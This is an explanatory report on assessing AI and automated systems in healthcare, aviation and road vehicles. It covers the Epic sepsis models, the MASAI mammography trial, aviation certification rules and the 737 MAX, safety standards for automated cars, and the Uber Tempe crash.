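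The best-known of these tests came from the University of Michigan in 2021. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all admitted patients.

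Suppose 70 of every 1,000 patients in a hospital develop sepsis. At those rates, the model would flag about 190 patients, of whom 23 would have sepsis and 167 would not. It would miss the other 47 patients with sepsis, about two-thirds of all cases. Flagging 190 patients at random would catch about 13 cases, so the model was better than chance, but staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

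Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for independent tests of the first model, or from slightly worse than chance to good. A hospital could not know how well the model would perform without testing it on its own patients.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on that order may be correct but gives the doctor little new information. They also mention that the labels for sepsis did not come from clinical criteria, another case of a convenient proxy replacing the real target.

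Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method, is trained on each hospital's own past patients and defines sepsis by an international clinical standard. In February 2025, Epic staff told the researchers in a video meeting that the new model had scored between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then examined 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had started using it. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold so the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

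| Health system | Score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Typical warning before staff acted on suspected sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 7.1 hours | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 3.4 hours | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 1.4 hours | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 3.2 hours | 20% |

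These results support Epic's figures, and the new model beat the old one at every site. The old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The last column matters because the analysis left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count yet. It followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from that hour if there is no blood count, because they are unreliable. But these patients still need treatment. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54 per cent at Emory, not 60 per cent.

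False alarms also remain common. Staff would have had to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The net-benefit rule gives a rough estimate of whether the alerts are worthwhile. For a hospital that would act at a 10 per cent risk, nine needless reviews cancel out one newly found case. At Michigan, 100 flagged patients would include 13 with sepsis and 87 without, so the alerts would do net good only if about 10 of the 13 were cases staff had not already recognised. At Oregon, where 26 of the 100 would have sepsis, about eight would be enough. Whether the software is worth buying could therefore depend on where it is used.

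Some evidence suggests that many of the alerts tell staff something they don't already know. When the model was right, it typically flagged patients hours before anyone ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate, which can rise in sepsis. However, a nurse can be worried about a patient well before such an order appears in the record. The study also counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff eventually ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. Because staff could see the alerts, an alert could have prompted those steps and so been more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of sepsis after the new model came into use, which suggests that this effect was not large.

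They did not design the study to measure deaths, and they call for research that does.

Hospitals made their mistake with the first model when they adopted it, because they accepted a general claim about accuracy without checking it for their own patients and staff. Many also seem to have had no rule for withdrawing it. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one. A hospital may be justified in keeping the old model if it has tested it and got a result near the top of the range. But the new model did better at all four sites in the study, so a hospital that keeps the old one should be able to explain why.

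### The MASAI trial

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and radiologists who do this work are in short supply. AI was expected to let them do fewer readings without missing more cancers. Earlier evidence came mostly from tests on old images, in which the software roughly matched radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, known as MASAI, tested whether this would hold in the screening programme itself.

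Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, much as CAD had done.

An early safety check covered the first 80,033 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that chance could still explain. The same report says that 1.5 per cent of women in each group had a false alarm. In the full trial the rates were 6.4 and 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of about 29 per cent that is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of readings fell by 44 per cent with AI. Reading each mammogram only once would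 have halved the number, so only a small share of women in the AI group had a second reader.

A higher detection rate does not show that women benefit, as the rise in early-stage growths with CAD showed. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. If AI made radiologists miss dangerous cancers, this rate should rise.

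In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data were compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. Under the protocol, AI counted as no worse than standard reading if the trial could rule out an increase of 20 per cent, which it narrowly did.

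The 20 per cent margin weighs risk against benefit by accepting the possibility of up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for a much lighter workload. People may disagree about whether that is a fair exchange, but the researchers chose the margin before the trial and had to judge the result by it.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases" and 12 per cent fewer interval cancers. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that AI-supported reading is unlikely to be much worse than standard reading on this measure. The AI group also had fewer large and fewer aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as a description.

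MASAI provides much better evidence about benefit than exists for CAD or the sepsis model. Randomisation made the two groups alike, so differences in the women or their clinics are unlikely to explain the results. The trial compared radiologists using the software with the care that Swedish women would otherwise have had. It followed the women for two years, long enough to find cancers that the screening had missed.

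### What MASAI leaves open

The most difficult open question is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery and other treatment she does not need. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses included overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint.

Randomisation should have put about the same number of cancers into each group. At screening, radiologists using AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Over the next two years, 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 appeared in that group. The fall in interval cancers therefore accounts for only about one in seven of the extra cancers found. Without AI, the others might have been found at a later screening or not at all.

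The reported sensitivity, 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, does not resolve this, although the difference is probably real. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5 per cent. An overdiagnosed cancer adds equally to the numerator and the denominator, which raises the sensitivity even though finding that cancer does not benefit the woman.

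A European expert panel is more optimistic. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, it argues that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is a good reason to expect that many of the women benefited. CAD, by contrast, mainly found more growths confined to the ducts. But some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. If the extra cancers were mostly ones that would otherwise have been found later, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screenings, provided radiologists read both groups' mammograms the same way from then on.

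The results may not hold elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that the increase in detection comes from one randomised trial in one country with one AI system. The review estimates that such software working alone has an average accuracy of about 0.89, but that its accuracy in a new screening programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. It therefore recommends local testing before use and a second randomised trial in another health system.

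American clinics differ especially from those in MASAI because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save. In the study by Lehman and colleagues, radiologists called back about 9 women in 100, compared with about 2 in 100 in MASAI. An American trial would need one radiologist without AI as its baseline. It might find a larger or smaller gain in detection, or a different number of false alarms.

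The software has also changed since the trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The new version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For cancers that had appeared between screenings, the figure went from 45.0 to 44.5 per cent. The new version therefore seems better at recognising cancers that radiologists already find, but shows no sign of improvement on those they miss. The trial's results probably apply to the new version, but the trial did not test it.

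Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says there is a "rather low bar to get started", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. Installation may be that simple, but the experience with Epic's first model suggests that a region should also test the software on its own past mammograms.

Evidence on deaths will take longest, and a trial of this size may never provide it. The two groups differed by only 11 interval cancers, so any difference in deaths would probably be small and appear years later. Regions that adopt the software can keep counting interval cancers, and could agree now to return to two readers if the rate rises more than 20 per cent above its earlier level.

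## Aviation: rules for AI and the Boeing 737 MAX case

Aviation regulators limit how often each kind of failure may happen, and a manufacturer has to show that its aircraft meets these limits before it carries passengers. Regulators are still working out how to apply the limits to machine learning.

### One in a billion flight hours

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and rates the worst credible result. The rating determines how often the failure may happen and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the software and electronics behind the function. For large airliners, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses roughly this scale:

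| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Development level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |

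The figure of one in a billion comes from old accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The 100 was a round number, not a count. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

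In practice, engineers apply the probability limits only to hardware. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) explains that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous process for finding and correcting errors. Under DO-178C, the usual software standard, level A software must meet 71 objectives and level D software must meet 26.

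### Why learned software fits poorly

Much of that rigour consists of tracing code to requirements. Engineers derive detailed requirements from general ones, write code for each, and check that no code lacks a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that machine learning breaks these links, because a neural network may have thousands of numerical weights that nobody can trace to a requirement. Ordinary code coverage tests don't help much either. A network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a few test images could exercise nearly all of it and reveal little about what the network has learned.

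Pai expects regulators to require probability targets for learned components as well, and works through an example. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the pilots if they approach one. A failure to warn them is rated minor because the pilots are supposed to be looking for the signs anyway, so the limit is 1 in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this among the possible causes and allowing for an average of two signs per flight, Pai arrives at a target of 2 in 10,000 for the learned component.

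At 30 knots, an aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking hard. If the system can see a sign from 85 metres away, it has about 1.2 seconds to detect it, during which it examines 12 images. Suppose it gives a warning if the network finds the sign in at least six of them. If the network misses 12 per cent of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in seven or more is:

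Σ (k = 7 to 12) C(12, k) × 0.12ᵏ × 0.88¹²⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00016

If the target is the chance of missing any one sign, a network that is wrong about one image in eight would meet it only if its errors in different images were independent. But images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if low sun hides the sign in one, it probably hides it in the rest. In the worst case the system would miss 12 per cent of signs, 600 times the target. The developer therefore needs to know how often aircraft will meet such conditions, which an average accuracy figure doesn't show.

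The target also depends on how pilots use the warning. If they come to rely on it and stop looking for signs themselves, a missed sign could have much worse effects than the "minor" rating assumes.

### EASA's approach

EASA has published the more detailed proposals for AI. Under these, a developer starts with a concept of operations, which describes the system's task, users and operating conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines narrow conditions for an experimental network that finds the runway in camera images: clear daylight, no fog, distinctive markings, and a single, fully visible runway. Narrow conditions make the network easier to test but reduce its benefit, since pilots need the least help finding a runway on a clear day.

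The developer then classifies the system by its relationship with the people using it. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. Level 0 systems process information without interacting directly with a user or affecting a decision. Level 1 systems assist people, for example by helping a pilot analyse a situation. Level 2 systems can make decisions or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention.

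EASA uses learning assurance as a substitute for tracing every line of code. The developer has to show that the training data represent the operating conditions, estimate how much the network's performance could fall on new inputs, and show that small changes in the input don't cause erratic results. This evidence has to connect to the ordinary safety assessment. The approach is sensible, but it is still hard to show by testing that a failure is very rare. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance only up to level C, and only for some applications, including recognizing runway signs.

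On human factors, EASA asks whether people can realistically perform the role they are given in both normal and abnormal operations. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants developers to address training, alerts, and how a pilot can override the system and recover.

The ethics assessment covers harms that a conventional safety assessment might leave out. Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists duties to avoid unfair bias and, for Level 2 systems, to prevent the system from manipulating users or encouraging attachment or addiction. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also includes privacy, environmental impact and the loss of skills. Unlike the PRAISE template, these objectives don't require the developer to compare each group's benefits with its risks.

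EASA also surveyed 231 aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI (EASA, 2025). Their average acceptance rating was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use. Many feared losing skills. The survey can help identify objections that crews and engineers might raise, but it did not include passengers, who would bear much of the risk.

Most of these rules are still proposals. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in November 2025 to bring the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal would adapt the general requirements to particular areas of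 aviation.

In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules.

### The FAA and the unfinished standard

The FAA wants to begin with low-risk uses and allow uses where failure would be more severe as it gains experience. Its roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A manufacturer can test a fixed network and then test each update before releasing it. If the software changes during flights, nobody can approve each version beforehand, so the FAA treats learning AI as a research topic.

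The two agencies also disagree about how to describe AI systems. EASA's guidance discusses "human-AI teaming", while the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) advises against words like "teaming" and "assistant" because they can mislead pilots about what a system can do. The FAA also wants responsibility to stay with the designer. The agency's roadmap leaves ethics outside its scope, except where an issue such as biased training data affects safety.

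Manufacturers also lack an agreed method for complying. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, has worked on one since 2019. Its standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in June 2027. Meanwhile, the FAA agrees requirements with companies project by project. This lets work continue, but a company can't be sure at the start what evidence will be enough.

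### No duty to show a benefit

These rules generally don't require a manufacturer to show that an AI system is worth having. US regulations require equipment to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, and the manufacturer chooses the function. The FAA's automation framework says applicants should be free to pursue "automation concepts of their choosing" as long as they assure safety.

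EASA says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that some applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but it doesn't require such a benefit for approval. It expects its proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety and to benefit the industry through innovation and efficiency. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the rules should "significantly reduce" the risks of deploying high-risk AI, but that benefit would come from regulating AI rather than from using it.

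Aviation's limits can exclude a system that would save lives. Suppose a landing aid prevented five fatal crashes per billion flight hours but caused two by malfunctioning. It would pass the positive risk balance test, since there would be three fewer crashes overall. But its malfunctions would exceed the limit of one per billion hours, so the manufacturer would have to improve it before it could be used.

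This limit, like the French target for driverless shuttles, is easiest to defend when a better design could meet it. The rules still leave airlines to decide whether the system is worth its cost. Airlines have good reasons to check whether it saves fuel or training, but may have less reason to ask whether a simpler system would be just as safe.

### A neural network for collision avoidance

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It often gives needless alerts. The newer ACAS X family uses a large table that scores each possible instruction in each situation. Christensen and colleagues report that the raw table needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Even a greatly reduced version for horizontal manoeuvres needs more than two gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

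A neural network can reproduce most of the table in far less space. Its benefit is the memory it saves, since any reduction in needless alerts comes from the table. To justify using the network, the airline would have to compare its costs with those of a computer with more memory or another way of compressing the table.

The main hazard is that the network gives different advice from the table and sends the aircraft towards the other aircraft. The best networks in the study matched at least 97 per cent of the table. An error rate of up to 3 per cent would be far too high for such a system, so the researchers added a "Safety Net". They ran the network on every entry and stored the ones it got wrong in a second, smaller table. In flight, the software would look in the small table first and use the network only if it found nothing there. If the full table had a million entries and the network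 got 97 per cent of them right, the small table would hold 30,000.

The researchers checked every entry in the original table, and the combined system gave the same advice each time. This is much stronger evidence than a test on a sample. The combined system also takes up nearly 1,000 times less space than the table for horizontal advice and more than ten times less for vertical advice.

However, the check covers only the points in the table, and real aircraft also encounter situations between those points. The study used simplified, open-source versions of the system, and in the horizontal version both aircraft always flew at the same fixed speed. The full versions cover up to 10,000 times as many situations. A perfect copy would also repeat any mistake in the original table. The method is promising for this task, but it wouldn't work for the runway camera, because nobody can list every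 possible image with its correct answer.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a fatal flaw in a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning, but the case is relevant to AI because Boeing's justification depended on an untested assumption about how people would respond when the automation went wrong.

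Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It put larger engines on the existing 737 design so that airlines would save fuel and their pilots could fly the new version without expensive simulator training. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed such training. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to treat any new system as a minor change.

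The new engines sat further forward and higher, which affected how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) became too high.

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained in September 2019 that this rating assumed pilots would recognise the problem, correct the tail's position with switches on the control wheel and, if necessary, cut power to the tail's motor. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. But it didn't simulate the sensor failure that might cause this movement, so its test pilots didn't face the other alarms the failure would set off.

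Boeing also had evidence that a slow response could be fatal. According to the House committee, company records listed a typical reaction time of about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, concluded in October 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had made this seem acceptable. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have excluded the design. A Boeing engineer asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but the company kept the design.

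Suppose false readings triggered MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, the highest rate allowed for a major failure, and one crew in 100 failed to recover. The aircraft would then crash once in 10 million flight hours, 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Rating the failure as major was therefore safe only if almost every crew responded correctly.

After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it. An international review commissioned by the FAA found that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard assessment to reflect the changes and had not adequately reviewed its assumptions.

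The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds, and the pilots' manuals did not mention the system. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. A jury acquitted one of the two of fraud in 2022.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A wrongly calibrated sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain corrected it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who didn't correct it enough. The crew of the previous flight had met the same fault and landed safely after cutting power to the tail's motor, but their report didn't give the next crew a full account.

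The FAA reminded airlines of the procedure for cutting the power and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a software fix. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

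### What Boeing and the investigators dispute

After the crashes, Boeing maintained that MCAS had met the certification requirements and that pilots already had a procedure for dealing with it. The KNKT's findings partly support this, since it found that Boeing's assumptions followed industry guidelines and listed maintenance and the crew's actions among nine contributing factors. The House committee replied that the rules were inadequate if an aircraft model could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

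Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, gave the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause of the second crash. The NTSB agreed that they were a cause, but said the report should also have included the crew's inadequate use of the trim switches and failure to reduce thrust. French investigators made similar criticisms. The NTSB also thought the sensor had failed because a bird had probably struck it, while the Ethiopian report attributed the failure to an electrical fault.

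Boeing's justification relied on the assumption that crews would cope, so a crew's failure to cope is evidence against it, even if the pilots made mistakes. In its 2025 framework, the FAA acknowledges the wider problem that traditional methods of assessing failures don't consider the range of pilot behaviour. In a 2021 court agreement with the families of the Ethiopian Airlines crash victims, Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages and did not blame the pilots.

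The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it up with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had promised airlines they could avoid.

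## Road vehicles: safer than human drivers as the test

Regulators have mostly chosen to compare automated cars with a human driver, rather than set a fixed limit for each failure as aviation regulators do. The comparison is appealing because so many people already die on the roads, more than 37,000 in the US in 2016 according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). But the result depends on which human driver regulators choose, and a developer usually has to make the comparison before its cars have driven enough to support it.

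### How the human driver became the standard

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) adopted the best-known form of the comparison, positive risk balance. Under its rule, a system must be expected to cause less harm than human driving, so a developer can meet the rule with a forecast. The commission also treated automated driving as "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than people do, according to a summary by the Australian research centre iMOVE. The comparison can therefore justify speeding up a car's deployment as well as forbidding it.

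The commission only gave advice, but Britain has since written a similar test into law. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles, as the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains. The second aim is a positive risk balance for the whole road network, but the first is stricter because many drivers are not careful.

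The government published ten draft principles in June 2026. They describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably, and include no numerical target. The government says this is because British trials are too small to give statistically significant results, and because crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. It assumes cars that behave like careful drivers will crash less often. That is plausible, but a learned system could pass every behavioural test and still fail in a situation no person would find difficult. The yearly report on the fleet's performance, which the act also requires, will be a better test of whether the roads are safer. Further rules are due by the second half of 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

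A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted nearly the same wording in June 2026, when it approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The regulations require performance at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must submit to audits of their safety management, show that their simulations are credible, and keep monitoring the cars after sale. One of the leaders of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

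The main regulation, number 185, is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries party to the underlying agreement, and the regulation takes effect six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States and China belong to a different agreement, which has a parallel set of rules.

Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before selling them. Manufacturers can choose to follow UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It requires a safety case that covers topics such as machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. It doesn't set an acceptable crash rate, so the developer must choose one and defend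 it to an independent assessor. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has discussed UL 4600 as one possible part of a federal safety framework. Koopman and Widen want developers to follow such standards because crash statistics come too late. Koopman wrote the first draft of UL 4600, so the recommendation is not neutral, but the point about statistics is correct.

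### Average, sober or expert

Before the British act, the Law Commissions proposed three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

Suppose human drivers in a region have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles. Impaired drivers cover 5 per cent of those miles and have 30 of the crashes. The other drivers have 70 crashes in 95 million miles, or about 74 per 100 million. An automated car with 80 crashes per 100 million miles would be 20 per cent safer than the average driver but 9 per cent more dangerous than an unimpaired one. If the region used the French multiplier of 0.2 for a competent and careful driver, the limit would be 20 crashes per 100 million miles,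 and the car's rate would be four times that.

Matching an expert driver would be an even harder standard. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering such a standard for systems that keep a car in its lane. It would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

Where a car is driven can affect its death rate as much as how well it is driven. Koopman and Widen give recent rates of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK. A car twice as safe as the average American driver would still have a higher death rate than the average British driver. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate of the safest. The British draft therefore says that comparisons should be with sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places.

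The human driver's car also affects the comparison. Koopman (2023) told a congressional committee that the average American death rate includes people who don't wear seat belts and drive cars too old to have modern safety features. If a new automated car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars don't, the braking system might account for the whole improvement. The automated driver could even be more dangerous than a person driving the same car, and the car's overall death rate would still look better than average. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy".

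Some people want a much higher standard. In a survey led by Peng Liu, which Koopman and Widen cite, respondents would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but considered the risk broadly acceptable only at about a hundred times as safe. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* argues that the cars should be ten times as safe overall and no worse than people in any one set of conditions. The British government rejected a higher standard because nobody has defined one and because it would delay cars that could prevent deaths. The second reason is stronger, and it depends on how many deaths a delay would cause.

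### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated that cost in 2017. They compared a policy of allowing automated cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until the cars are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In outline, their model calculates each year's road deaths as:

deaths = miles driven × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

Here, s is the share of miles that automated cars drive, h is the death rate per mile with human drivers, and a is the rate with automated cars. The model's user supplies the assumptions about how quickly automated cars spread and improve, and how total driving and the safety of ordinary cars change.

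In one scenario, self-driving cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In a second scenario, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040, spread somewhat faster and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves tried 500 sets of assumptions. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early introduction saved more lives over the first 15 years in nearly all of them and over 30 years in every one.

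Under the formula, automated cars that drive 2 per cent of the miles and are 10 per cent safer than human drivers prevent about 74 of 37,000 deaths a year. If they drive 80 per cent of the miles and are 90 per cent safer, they prevent 72 per cent of all deaths. Almost all the benefit therefore comes decades later, and this assumes that early sales lead to better cars and wider use. If developers could improve the cars nearly as fast with small fleets and simulation, waiting for a larger safety margin would cause far fewer extra deaths.

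Public reaction could also undo the gain. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right answer was probably somewhere between the two policies. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.)

Koopman and Widen object that nobody can know in advance that a car is 10 per cent safer. By one calculation, cars would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers, and the early fleets were far too small for that. If the cars were actually 10 per cent more dangerous, there would be 74 extra deaths in the first year instead of 74 lives saved. The people who died would have borne that risk so that others could travel more safely in the future.

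A real improvement could also shift harm onto pedestrians, as in the shuttle example. Koopman and Widen imagine cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. Under the British draft, automated cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group, and the imaginary robo-taxi in the PRAISE template would have to meet a similar condition.

The final objection is that courts assign blame for what happened in a particular crash, whatever the driver's overall record. As Koopman and Widen put it, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want automated cars to obey traffic law even if the cars are safer overall than human drivers. They also want developers to count every crash, not only those where the car was at fault, because a careful driver avoids many collisions that other people would have caused.

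A forecast of a small improvement in safety is therefore a weak reason to expose the public to risk, particularly if the developer has no good system for finding its own mistakes. But it does not follow that regulators should wait until the vehicles are nearly perfect.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB published its findings in November 2019.

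The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second after such a detection, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

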